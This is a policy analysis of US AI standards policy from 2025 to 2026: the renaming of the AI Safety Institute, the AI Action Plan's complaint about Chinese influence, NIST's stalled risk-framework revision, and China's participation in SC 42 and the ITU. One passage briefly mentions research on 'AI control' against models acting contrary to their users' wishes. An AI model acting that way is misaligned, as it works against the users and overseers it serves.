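Lutnick told the Center to develop tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. The Institute was already working with most of them under the 2024 memorandum. He also said the Center would cooperate with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

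He did not repeat Biden's instruction that the Institute report to the president every year on its safety tests, whether the models it tested needed fixing, and whether its methods were good enough. The first report was due in July 2025 under the memorandum.

The last task differs most from the Institute's former purpose. The Center was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work with the Information Technology Laboratory "to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". In 2024 the Institute's third goal had been to "support institutions, communities, and coordination around AI safety", according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Biden's memorandum had called for the United States to build an international framework for AI governance with allies and partners.

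Trump had made "global AI dominance" national policy in January, and Lutnick now extended that goal to standards. He did not define dominance or explain how to measure it. The Center had few ways to achieve it in SC 42, where NIST has no vote. Its scientists could draft proposals, publish test methods that others might copy, and persuade American companies to send more engineers. Calling the goal "dominance" could make some of this harder, because NIST had argued in 2024 that a standard spreads widely only if people see it as neutral.

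Opposing foreign regulation is a job for trade negotiators and diplomats, and the Institute's scientists had been neither. Their expertise could still help in such disputes. If a foreign government required a test that measured nothing of value, for example, the Center could publish evidence against it. But foreign scientists might trust the Center's findings less if they saw it as an advocate for American companies.

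### Continuity or new priorities

Trade groups welcomed the announcement. The Business Software Alliance offered to share its experience with the Center, and the Information Technology Industry Council praised the continued emphasis on voluntary testing, according to CIO Dive. People who followed AI policy interpreted what Lutnick had done in two main ways.

Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the Center as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He credited the Institute's survival to support from both parties, industry and the public. He also approved of the Center's attention to risks from domestic and foreign models, and asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority.

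The parts of the statement about testing support this reading, as do the Center's later actions. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that the Center had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute to find security problems in the two companies' systems, and that both companies had made improvements as a result. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Even the emphasis on innovation had a precedent. When the Institute signed its first agreements in 2024, Kelly called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation", as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

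But Carson's description fits the tests better than the mission. The Institute had defined its mission as building the science of AI safety, and Lutnick did not ask for that. The attention to foreign models that Carson praised was also mostly new.

Carvão became more critical of the change in the month after the announcement. On June 4 he wrote in his newsletter that the Center retained some of the Institute's core objectives and that the change might be a positive step, though he wondered "whether security will be enough for a safe future". By July 3, he and his co-authors called the new name a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities". They associated the Institute with reducing long-term risks and public accountability, and the Center with innovation, speed and global competitiveness. They asked who would define the Center's standards and what would happen to the Institute's safety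 work.

The text supports them on priorities. Lutnick removed safety, civil rights and autonomy from the list and added competition with adversaries, opposition to foreign rules and dominance of standards. NIST later made a similar change to the Institute's consortium of companies and universities. It dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name in May 2026 and made promoting US-developed AI part of the group's work, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

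Carvão and his co-authors are less convincing when they describe the new approach as "speed over scrutiny". Four of the six tasks involve evaluating AI systems, and the Center was to examine models from more countries than the Institute had. Lutnick did not remove any power to slow companies down, because the Institute never had any. He changed which dangers the government's testers would look for and whose models they would test.

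Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes and took bias off the agenda, and both kept tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks. Only the American statement told a testing body to measure international competition, oppose foreign regulation and secure dominance of standards. A general loss of political enthusiasm for the word "safety" could explain the shared changes but not the competitive tasks, which fit better with Executive Order 14179, the Paris speech and the alarm over DeepSeek.

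Under either interpretation, it was unclear how much of its mandate the Center could carry out. Axios had suggested in May that NIST's funding would be a better guide to the administration's priorities than the name. The administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget, although Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that it planned to maintain funding for AI research. Experienced staff were leaving. A week after Lutnick's announcement, Craig Burkhardt, an acting director, presented the Center to NIST's advisory committee. His slides (Burkhardt 2025, *NIST Announcements*) also listed an acting director for the office that coordinates NIST's standards work.

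## July 2025: what the AI Action Plan says about standards and China

On July 23, seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, his secretary of state and national security adviser. The plan's three "pillars" are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The passage on Chinese influence is in the third pillar, on page 20, and has one paragraph and one recommended action.

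### The passage on Chinese influence

Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the White House names six organisations that have proposed frameworks or strategies for AI:

- the United Nations;
- the OECD;
- the G7;
- the G20;
- the ITU;
- the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates internet names and addresses.

The list ends with "and others". Of the six organizations it names, only the ITU is a standards body that works on AI. The list omits ISO, IEC, IEEE and SC 42.

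The White House expresses support for like-minded countries that work together on AI, and then makes three complaints. It objects that too many of the international efforts have:

- advocated "burdensome regulations";
- used vague "codes of conduct" to promote cultural agendas at odds with American values;
- come under the influence of Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

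Only the third complaint concerns China. It is about companies rather than the Chinese government, and it covers only one family of technologies. The White House cites no proposal, committee or vote to support it.

The other two complaints could apply just as well to American allies. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and the G7 agreed the best-known AI code of conduct in 2023, with the Biden administration taking part. On the day the plan appeared, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published reactions from its experts (Brookie, Herr and colleagues). One of them, Trisha Ray, saw in the passage "an apparent jibe at the G7 Code of Conduct".

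Other readers disagreed about whom the White House was accusing. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, a commentary for Tech Policy Press, concluded that the administration was apparently more annoyed by regulations and codes than by Chinese influence. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* describes the plan as alleging Chinese interference in the regulations and codes. The wording supports Mok, because the White House joined the three complaints with "or" and mentioned Chinese companies only in the last, although the heading gives the impression that the whole paragraph is about China.

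In a single sentence, the plan recommends that the State and Commerce departments use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The sentence mentions neither NIST nor the Center. The Center's omission is surprising because the plan names it in 16 other recommended actions, and especially because Lutnick had told it in June to help secure US dominance of international AI standards.

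The passage leaves out most of what an official would need to carry it out. It contains no budget, staffing level, target or deadline, and it does not rank the six organisations. It also does not distinguish between the ITU and the G7, which make decisions differently. Every member state has one vote in the ITU, so the United States can be outvoted and has to win over dozens of governments, many of them in poorer countries. The G7 does not include China, and its declarations need every leader's agreement, so advocacy there mostly means persuading close allies in Europe, Canada and Japan to accept looser rules.

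Other parts of the plan are more specific. For example, the White House wanted the Center to hold meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year. Trump also signed three executive orders to accompany the plan, which according to Mok covered technology exports, permits for data centres and "woke AI" in the federal government. None was specifically about the passage on international bodies.

### Standards elsewhere in the plan

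Most of the plan's instructions about standards concern work inside the United States.

| Instruction | Who leads |
|---|---|
| Remove certain subjects from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | NIST |
| Test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship | The Center |
| Speed up national standards for AI in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture | NIST |
| Create technical standards for high-security AI data centres | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and NIST, including the Center |
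| Publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies | Director of National Intelligence |
| Bring AI into the standards and methods of incident response teams | NIST, including the Center |
| Recommend minimum quality standards for scientific data used in training AI | A federal science and technology council |

The instruction on national standards is based on a different view of standards from the one on page 20. The White House argued that slow adoption, more than any lack of good models, was holding AI back in large organisations. The reasons it gave for slow adoption included distrust, complicated regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". It therefore told NIST to bring together companies, public bodies and academics in each field, and to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. A hospital that can check a product against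 an agreed standard may be more willing to buy it. ANSI's members could later submit such standards to SC 42 as American proposals, but the White House did not make that connection.

The test for Communist Party talking points was new. In June Lutnick had asked the Center to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, without mentioning political content in their output. The plan calls for the Center to research such content and publish its evaluations "as appropriate", which allows it to keep results private.

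To address political slant in American models, the White House chose federal purchasing rules instead of asking the Center to test the models. Agencies were to buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

The Center was also to lead the government's evaluation of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, for national security risks. The plan mostly repeats Lutnick's June statement on this, in places almost word for word. It adds radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons to the statement's biological and chemical ones, and it draws attention to foreign AI in critical infrastructure. The White House reasoned that because American models were ahead, the dangers in them would probably preview what adversaries would soon have. By that reasoning, even someone who cares only about competition with China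 has a reason to test American models thoroughly.

### The unfinished revision of NIST's risk framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop or use AI. NIST released it on January 26, 2023, after public comments and workshops, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The guide divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is not an international standard, but NIST promised to keep it in line with such standards, and companies can use it alongside ISO/IEC 42001.

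The Action Plan tells NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI risk framework. The executive summary of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) uses none of those three terms, but it warns that AI can amplify "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and calls for technology that is "equitable and accountable". It also lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and makes sustainability a core concept of responsible AI. The instruction could mean deleting a few phrases and leaving all of this in place, or rewriting these passages and changing what the framework asks organisations to consider.

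A broad edit would also make the framework less consistent with international texts. NIST took its definition of sustainability from ISO/IEC TR 24368, an SC 42 report on ethical and societal concerns. If NIST removed sustainability, the SC 42 report would still include it, and American companies that follow both would have two different accounts of responsible AI to work with.

By early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan's instruction, NIST had apparently not published a revised framework. In June 2026 NIST stated on its framework page only that version 1.0 "is being revised". In August it described a new version as "in progress" and cited the instruction. It gave no date for the new version in either place.

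The next version number will give some indication of how large the changes are. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) uses a new first number for major revisions and a decimal, such as 1.1, for minor ones. NIST also committed to recording every change in a table, so readers should be able to see what it removed.

The delay has affected NIST's Playbook of suggested actions for organisations that use the framework. In 2023, NIST planned to update the Playbook frequently, reviewing comments twice a year. By August 2026, it had decided to update the Playbook only after revising the framework. NIST has continued to work on other additions, and on April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for a version of the framework aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

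NIST can change its vocabulary quickly when it has to. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI", as Dickey reported in *AI by any other name*. NIST's main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day but still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Rewriting a guide that organisations have built into their procedures is harder than replacing a term on a web page, and NIST may also have been reluctant to rush a politically sensitive edit.

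### The safety research that remained

The plan kept a good deal of the technical work that people associate with AI safety. The White House acknowledged that the workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain a particular output. It recommended a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, with help from the Center and the National Science Foundation. The programme was to cover three subjects:

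- interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs;
- AI control systems;
- adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs that someone has designed to make it fail.

The White House justified this in military terms, saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The Institute's rationale had been the public benefits of safe AI, but a researcher studying why models misbehave could do much the same work under either rationale. The reference to control is notable because Lutnick had dropped autonomy from the Center's tests in June. Researchers often use "AI control" to mean methods for preventing harm from a model that acts against its users' wishes. The White House did not define the term, so it may have meant something less specific.

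The plan has a section on evaluation. It calls for NIST and the Center to publish guidelines to help agencies test AI systems for their own purposes, and for the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to pay for secure places to test them. It also suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. That could give a voluntary test some legal force without a new statute, even though the plan elsewhere favors less regulation.

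The White House was firmer on biosecurity. It wanted every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. It asked for enforcement because it did not consider voluntary assurances enough.

NIST has followed up several of these recommendations. Its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents had more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin that cites and links to the Action Plan as the reason for the resulting report. The report covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Its scope is wider than the security focus of Lutnick's statement and close to what the Institute would have called safety.

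Work on testing has also continued. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation platform that would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on AI systems and defences against them, focusing on agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Comments were due by December 18. On November 24 the Center published its own draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it, and evaluators use the term especially for dangerous tasks such as making weapons.

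These documents are evidence that federal scientists kept working on the plan's technical recommendations. But most are drafts, announcements or summaries of discussions, so they provide little information about whether any AI system became safer. They also do not advance the recommendation on page 20, which depends on diplomats.

### The argument for using American influence

The White House did not set out its reasoning about standards and China step by step, but the plan implies an argument along these lines:

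1. The country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards.
2. Standards carry values.
3. Chinese influence over international bodies harms American interests.
4. The United States should therefore use its position in those bodies to promote its own approach.

The officials stated the first premise in their opening paragraph, where they wrote that the owner of the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military advantages. The government's website for the *AI Action Plan* repeats the claim but lists "security" benefits instead of military ones. The second premise is implicit in the call for governance that reflects American values, and in the hope that open models "founded on American values" could become global standards in parts of business and research. The third comes from the passage on page 20.

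The first premise is plausible for de facto standards. If most developers build on American chips and models, their habits will form around American products, and the administration's export programme relies on this effect. The premise is much less reliable for formal standards. In 2019 the United States had the world's leading technology companies, yet NIST found that American organisations lagged far behind in the ITU's standards arm.

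The first premise is also in some tension with the conclusion. If the largest ecosystem sets the standards regardless of what committees do, countering China in committees is hardly worth the effort. The White House could answer that the two routes reinforce each other, since popular products make good candidates for formal standards and formal standards help to sell products. That is reasonable, but it requires the government to put real resources into committee work, which is the slower route.

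Several critics doubted that the administration would counter Chinese influence in standards bodies as the plan proposed. Earlier that month, it had closed the State Department office responsible for countering China in multilateral technology standards forums, which Trey Herr called "a cruel irony". Graham Brookie warned that cuts to staff working on technology diplomacy and global norms could undercut the plan's international strategy. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, which compares the US plan with the one China published three days later, the China specialist Kenton Thibaut welcomed the passage on Chinese influence. But she found it hard to see how the United States would manage such delicate negotiations after losing staff who knew these bodies and had relationships inside them.

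This objection is persuasive because it doesn't depend on rejecting the administration's goal. It matters most for the ITU and the UN, which the passage names, and least for SC 42 and IEEE, where diplomats have little role.

A second group of objections concerned allies. Raul Brens described the plan's approach as "buy American, trust American" and expected it to "ring hollow" in European and Indo-Pacific countries that had built their own AI rules around transparency, climate action and digital equity. Ray thought the White House had undermined consensus-based governance efforts and needed to offer a positive vision of its own. In the later comparison, she added that a strategy of dominance undervalues the power to set an agenda, including by keeping subjects off it.

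The second premise makes this problem worse because, if standards carry values, other governments have the same reason to resist American standards that Washington has to resist Chinese ones. The United States also cannot get a draft through SC 42 alone, since negative votes from just over a quarter of the countries voting can block it. Much of its support would have to come from countries whose priorities the White House dismissed as "cultural agendas".

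Iria Puyosa, also of the Atlantic Council, wrote that governments in poorer countries could see the American goal of market dominance as confrontational, and might hesitate to depend on a power that seemed unwilling to consider their development needs. These governments' votes count most in the ITU. Rubio had endorsed the ITU's American leader for a second term, which Mok took as a sign that the administration recognised the ITU's importance despite its hostility to other UN bodies. The plan contains no offer to the governments whose support she would need.

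The best reply to these critics is that the United States has to be active in international bodies to influence them, and the plan calls for that. Ananya Kumar and Nitansha Bansal were encouraged by the plan's attention to diplomacy, and noted that the administration's earlier measures had been purely domestic in focus. They argued that leading international coordination could keep markets open and protect American companies from "regulatory fragmentation and protectionism". Brookie found more continuity with the Biden administration than the rhetoric implied, and saw the main break in "governance and guardrails". Biden's officials had also wanted to counter China and gather countries around an American vision, but they had supported neutral procedures as well, which made it easier for others to join.

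Just Security warned more broadly that AI governance could split into rival blocs and leave a vacuum, since neither Washington nor Beijing had proposed a credible way to bridge their differences. This seems too pessimistic about technical standards. Both countries take part in SC 42 and already accept its voting rules, and the White House recommended advocating within international bodies rather than withdrawing from them. The worry is more justified for political questions, such as what governments should forbid AI systems to do. No comparable procedure exists for those, and the plan's complaint about codes of conduct suggests that the administration did not much want one.

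Herr also asked what the United States was racing towards. The plan does not define what it would mean to win in an international standards body, so officials could present almost any result as progress. It also does not help readers judge how serious the Chinese challenge is. The third premise is a factual claim, but page 20 supports it only with half a sentence about facial recognition and surveillance.

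## How much influence China has in AI standards bodies

The Action Plan's claim about Chinese influence is partly right. Chinese organisations submit nearly half of the written contributions to the ITU's standards work and supply more than two-thirds of its editors. In SC 42, however, Americans hold the top posts, and Chinese experts have led work on about one in seven published documents. These figures measure effort better than influence, because a country can submit hundreds of papers without changing what anyone builds or buys.

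### China's strategy and how the state pays for it

China's main statement of policy is the National Standardization Development Outline, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in October 2021. It grew out of a research project called China Standards 2035. *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a study that Congress ordered and NIST commissioned from CIRA, the research centre of the US defence contractor Exovera, is one of the fullest accounts of the Outline in English. The Outline presents standards as a way to strengthen the economy, support new technology and open China to the world, and it lists AI among five priority fields for standards research. Under the Outline, officials must also promote Chinese standards through ISO, regional forums and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

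The Outline also covers domestic reform, with a goal of bringing 85% of Chinese standards into line with international ones, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). The Centre, an Australian research institute, points out that China could reach this figure by exporting its own standards or by adopting foreign ones. In AI, China has adopted SC 42's standards on terminology and management systems, and its AI committee also plans to turn Chinese standards into international ones.

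The Chinese government has a more direct role in standards bodies than the US government does. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* explains that a government agency, the Standardization Administration of China, represents the country in ISO and IEC, and the industry ministry represents it in the ITU. Beijing can therefore instruct its national member of ISO, whereas Washington cannot instruct its own.

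Chinese authorities reward participation in standards work. In March 2022 a district of Beijing offered up to 30,000 yuan, then about $4,700, to any organisation that helped to write an international standard. The national government also awards prizes, and it has committees report how many international posts they hold, how many experts they have registered and how many standards they have led. Exovera's CIRA found that some government bodies encourage participants to split one submission into several. These incentives produce large numbers whether or not the proposals are good, so counts of Chinese activity need careful interpretation.

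Several plans apply the strategy to AI. Guidelines from 2020 called for an initial system of AI standards by 2023. In July 2024 the industry ministry and three other agencies set targets for 2026 of more than 50 new national and industry standards and participation in more than 20 international ones. These targets are listed in *China's AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025) by SESEC, a project that the European Commission and Europe's standards bodies help fund so that Europeans can follow standards work in China.

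By December 2025 Chinese officials had identified 344 national and industry standards for their AI system, 64 more than in July, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Many were still in development. The new priorities included the protocols that AI agents use to find and communicate with each other, and a scale for grading how intelligent phones, televisions and other devices are. SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that officials again called for faster work on AI standards, this time for the five-year plan that runs to 2030, at a meeting of more than 2,000 experts that began in May 2026.

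### SC 42: a sizeable minority

The United States still has the strongest formal position in SC 42, where it holds the secretariat and the chair, but its position in the working groups has weakened. In 2022 Wo Chang of NIST led the working group on data. By December 2025 Chinese experts led that group and the one on computational approaches, two of the five main groups.

China had 106 registered experts in SC 42 in July 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). That is about 13% of the subcommittee's experts. The Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42 can recruit from a much larger base of 602 member companies.

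By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents and were leading five more in development. That was about 15% of the subcommittee's published documents and 8% of those in development, based on its September 2025 totals. SESEC's slides give a share of 13% without a stated denominator. None of these figures suggests that China is about to take over the subcommittee. The count of six may be slightly low, though, because it omits a 2019 big data vocabulary that, according to Exovera's CIRA, Huawei led before SC 42 took over the project.

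The titles are a more direct test of the White House's complaint about surveillance. The six published documents cover:

- data quality;
- the controllability of automated AI systems;
- how to measure the performance of classification models;
- the structure of knowledge engineering systems;
- computing devices for machine learning;
- computational approaches to AI.

The five standards in development include guidance on the risks of generative AI and a framework for describing models. None is explicitly about facial recognition or surveillance. Some could still apply to such systems, since a facial recognition model is often a classifier, but a method for measuring a classifier's errors is as useful to critics of the technology as to its makers.

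iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company, led the work on the overview of computational approaches, which SC 42 published in December 2021. The US government had put iFlytek on its trade blacklist in October 2019 over its part in the repression in Xinjiang. US officials have a legitimate concern about the company's presence in an international committee, but its presence is not evidence that the overview promotes surveillance.

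China's position is improving faster in the wider ISO and IEC joint committee to which SC 42 belongs. SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025) reports that Chinese experts led 69 of the joint committee's published standards in the five years from 2021, up from 32 in the previous five. These standards covered many subjects besides AI. The numbers, like most of the SC 42 figures, come from Chinese officials, whose system rewards high counts. ISO does not publish the nationality of a standard's authors, so outsiders cannot easily check the Chinese counts or produce an equivalent American figure.

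### The ITU: Chinese numbers and American absence

The ITU publishes better data, and the Chinese lead there is much larger. The most recent detailed count is in *情報通信分野のデジュール標準に関する動向調査* (2026), a survey published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The survey counted every contribution to the ITU's study groups in 2025. A contribution can be anything a member submits for discussion, from a complete draft to a small correction. The survey also counted rapporteurs, who lead the discussion of a topic, and editors, who write the drafts.

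| ITU standards work, 2025 | China | South Korea | United States | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 1,891 (47%) | 525 (13%) | 186 (5%) | 4,033 |
| Lead rapporteurs | 48 (32%) | 23 (15%) | 7 (5%) | 152 |
| Editors | 1,560 (68%) | 239 (10%) | 61 (3%) | 2,286 |

Of the 186 American contributions, 140 went to the study group on optical and other fixed networks, where US companies have equipment to sell. The other groups together received 46 American contributions and 1,431 Chinese ones. The group on the internet of things and smart cities received one American contribution and 178 Chinese ones, and the multimedia group received 17 and 321.

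China already led before the Japanese survey. Exovera's CIRA calculated that Chinese organisations sponsored or co-sponsored 29% of contributions in 2012 and 53% in 2021. The survey's later figure of 47% does not necessarily mean that China's share has fallen, because the survey used a different method. It counts a joint paper once for every country involved, which raises the total and lowers China's percentage.

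Nationality is also less clear than it looks in the table, because the ITU assigns a company to the country where it is headquartered, even if a foreign firm owns it. Huawei's subsidiary in Düsseldorf had a part in 85 contributions in 2025, more than half the number credited to Germany. Nokia, a Finnish company, was the most active contributor from the United States, and its Shanghai business had a part in 14 of the Chinese contributions.

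The editors' figure overstates China's influence, because a draft can have any number of editors. In December 2025 the study groups had 2,286 editors for about 1,270 drafts. China has been less dominant in posts that only one person can hold. Between 2017 and 2021, China, South Korea and Japan each chaired two of the 11 study groups. In the following period China chaired only one.

These figures cover all of telecommunications. Exovera's CIRA found Chinese editors or supporters on 19 of the 28 AI drafts that the ITU began between 2017 and 2020, and Chinese editors on 11 of 19 in the next period. One of those 11 was a roadmap for future AI standards, whose only editor was Chinese. China was much less prominent in most of the ITU's exploratory groups on AI, such as those on health and disaster management.

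### How many proposals become standards

Nearly every draft that reaches a decision in the ITU succeeds. Of the 2,766 drafts in progress between 2017 and 2022, the ITU recorded only two as "not approved", and neither had a Chinese sponsor. Chinese companies were listed as supporters of 646 drafts, or 23%. Almost two-thirds of the drafts named no supporters, and Chinese companies were listed on 65% of those that did.

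These figures do not show that more than 99% of Chinese proposals become standards, because the two failures exclude drafts that the ITU discontinued or carried over to the next period. A weak proposal is more likely to be dropped without a vote than to be voted down. The figures also exclude ideas that study groups declined to work on. No public record shows how much of each contribution ended up in a finished text. Even a rough success rate cannot be calculated for SC 42, because ISO does not publish voting histories either.

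If the ITU rarely rejects drafts, as its high approval rate suggests, a country that starts many of them will end up with many standards, and other countries have to object early to have much effect. But an approved standard can still go unused. The Japanese survey treats downloads as a sign of market interest. It found that the most downloaded texts came from the groups on fixed networks and multimedia, which it linked to the ITU's traditional strengths in transmission and in audio and video coding.

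### The facial recognition and surveillance proposals

The best-known evidence for the White House's complaint is a December 2019 Financial Times article based on leaked ITU documents. The documents showed that Chinese companies were proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and surveillance in cities and vehicles. The companies included the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, the surveillance camera maker Dahua, and the state-owned operator China Telecom.

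At least one proposal had already succeeded. In June 2019 the ITU adopted a standard for "smart" street lights that ZTE had helped to promote and that allowed for video monitoring. Such a standard describes what a system should be able to do and how its parts fit together. It makes cameras a normal feature of the product without requiring cities to install them, and a city that copies the text into a tender may buy cameras without much debate.

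The facial recognition proposals are harder to trace from draft to finished text. The ITU publishes its final standards without the names of editors and supporters, and only members can see the full text of drafts and contributions. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what ZTE or Dahua requested with what the other members accepted. Without that comparison, neither critics nor defenders of the ITU can show whether the study group kept a Chinese company's wording or removed anything objectionable.

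Critics also worried about who attended the ITU's meetings. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a free expression group, told the Financial Times that few experts on human rights or data protection did. Engineers can agree that a facial recognition system works well without considering whether the police should have it.

It is also unclear who uses the resulting standards. Experts told the newspaper that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, sometimes because they lack the resources to write their own. Chinese companies do sell to these regions. A January 2020 report for a US congressional commission, cited by Exovera's CIRA, identified 398 exports of Chinese smart city technology to 106 countries. But a city may have bought the technology because it was cheap or came with a loan, and exports on that scale would probably have happened without an ITU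 standard. Exovera's CIRA recommended that the United States give standards organisations extra funding only if they publish data on who adopts their standards, which would help to settle the question.

The three companies were still active in the ITU in 2025. China Telecom had a part in 599 contributions, ZTE in 223, and Dahua, the surveillance company, in only 10. Most of ZTE's went to the group on fixed networks. The case therefore supports the Action Plan's claim that Chinese companies tried to shape such standards, but it provides much less support for the idea that they succeeded.

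### A coordinated campaign or uneven influence

Analysts mostly agree that China participates heavily in AI standards bodies. They disagree about whether the Chinese government directs this participation, whether it changes the content of standards, and whether the bodies' rules can contain it.

The official strategy, the subsidies and the state's role in representing the country support the view that China poses a coordinated threat. Chinese officials and companies also work together openly. In May 2025 the industry ministry, China Telecom and ZTE jointly submitted a paper on how the ITU should organise its AI work, *Coordinated implementation of WTSA Resolution 101 on AI technologies* (China Telecom, MIIT and ZTE, 2025). Schaefer and Pletka make the more serious allegation that Beijing has told companies to block consensus in ITU study groups even against their own interests, and that delegates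 had to take phones into voting booths to prove that they had voted as instructed.

If the allegation is accurate, this would be an abuse of the process rather than ordinary lobbying. But participants in standards work told researchers cited by Exovera's CIRA that "Chinese actors rarely block anything" and that they tend to use the rules cleverly rather than break them. The allegation also implies that Chinese companies have commercial interests of their own, since nobody would need to instruct them otherwise. A company that earns a subsidy for each submission wants to make many submissions, a company with a patent wants one particular text, and the government may want something else.

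These interests can align only loosely, as they do in the generative AI guidance that China leads in SC 42. Experts from Alibaba Cloud contribute to the international document and also drafted the proposal for a Chinese national standard on the same subject. At a meeting in December 2025, one of them said that the national version would borrow the international framework but that the technical specifications were unlikely to suit China. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish their own version first. Chinese companies are thus leading an international standard that China does not plan to adopt as written, which does not look like a simple attempt to export Chinese rules.

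The number of proposals China submits doesn't fully measure its influence over the content of standards. International experts have accused Chinese participants of submitting many proposals that solve no real problem. But Exovera's CIRA also found that Chinese experts often write the vocabularies, roadmaps and reference architectures that later standards build on. Writing these documents can let a country define a field's terms and measures of success. In smart cities, China proposed that the joint committee of ISO and IEC study the subject, led the study, and then held every leadership post in the resulting working group through at least 2022. A Chinese expert won re-election as the group's convenor in 2025, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*.

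The best evidence that other countries can resist China's influence is the rejection of "New IP". In 2019 Huawei asked the ITU to begin work on a new set of internet protocols, an idea it had developed with two Chinese telecom operators and China's industry ministry. Huawei seemed well placed to succeed because the chair of the ITU group studying future networks came from its American subsidiary. Western governments, companies and internet engineers objected that the plan would split the internet and duplicate work elsewhere. In December 2020 the responsible study group refused to accept any work on New IP and banned discussion of it until March 2022.

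The defeat of New IP depended on its opponents taking part. In 2025 the same study group received 374 contributions from China and one from the United States. American companies might still organise against another proposal as alarming as New IP, but they would be less likely to notice a modest one that favoured a Chinese supplier.

Most industry experts trust the rules of ISO and IEC to prevent any one country from gaining outsized influence, and worry more about the ITU. The United States Studies Centre reached a similar conclusion about ISO and IEC after studying more than two decades of data. It found that China had become the most active participant in both, and that the number of its leadership posts in their technical committees had grown between fivefold and seventeenfold. But this rise mostly reflected China's economic growth, the Centre found, and European countries had more posts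 than their innovation output would predict. It saw no sign yet that China had captured either organisation, though it warned that this could change. The study covers every subject from logistics to electronics, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

Analysts also dispute how much influence China gains from leading a standards body. Hart (2025), in *China's Malign Influence at Home and Abroad*, told a Senate committee that having a Chinese secretary-general at the ITU from 2015 to 2022 gave Beijing a way to shape its standards in favour of Huawei and ZTE. She gave no example of a standard that changed as a result. She considers Chinese influence a serious threat but not a fixed one, arguing that the United States usually wins when it competes seriously, as it did when an American took over the post. China led four of the 15 UN specialised agencies in 2020 and only one by January 2025.

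The evidence best fits the more moderate view, except at the ITU. China has real influence over AI standards there, especially in smart cities and multimedia. Much of that influence exists because American organisations have chosen to work elsewhere, and US companies tend to prefer bodies such as IEEE. That preference may make commercial sense, but it leaves Chinese companies to write the documents that some poorer countries rely on.

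### China's July 2025 plan and its proposed AI organisation

China published its own AI plan, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, on July 26, 2025, three days after the American one. Premier Li Qiang presented it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan has 13 points and says more about formal standards than the White House's passage on international bodies. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) summarises its main proposals on the subject:

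- more dialogue between national standards bodies, and use of the ITU, ISO and IEC;
- faster work on technical standards for security, industry and ethics;
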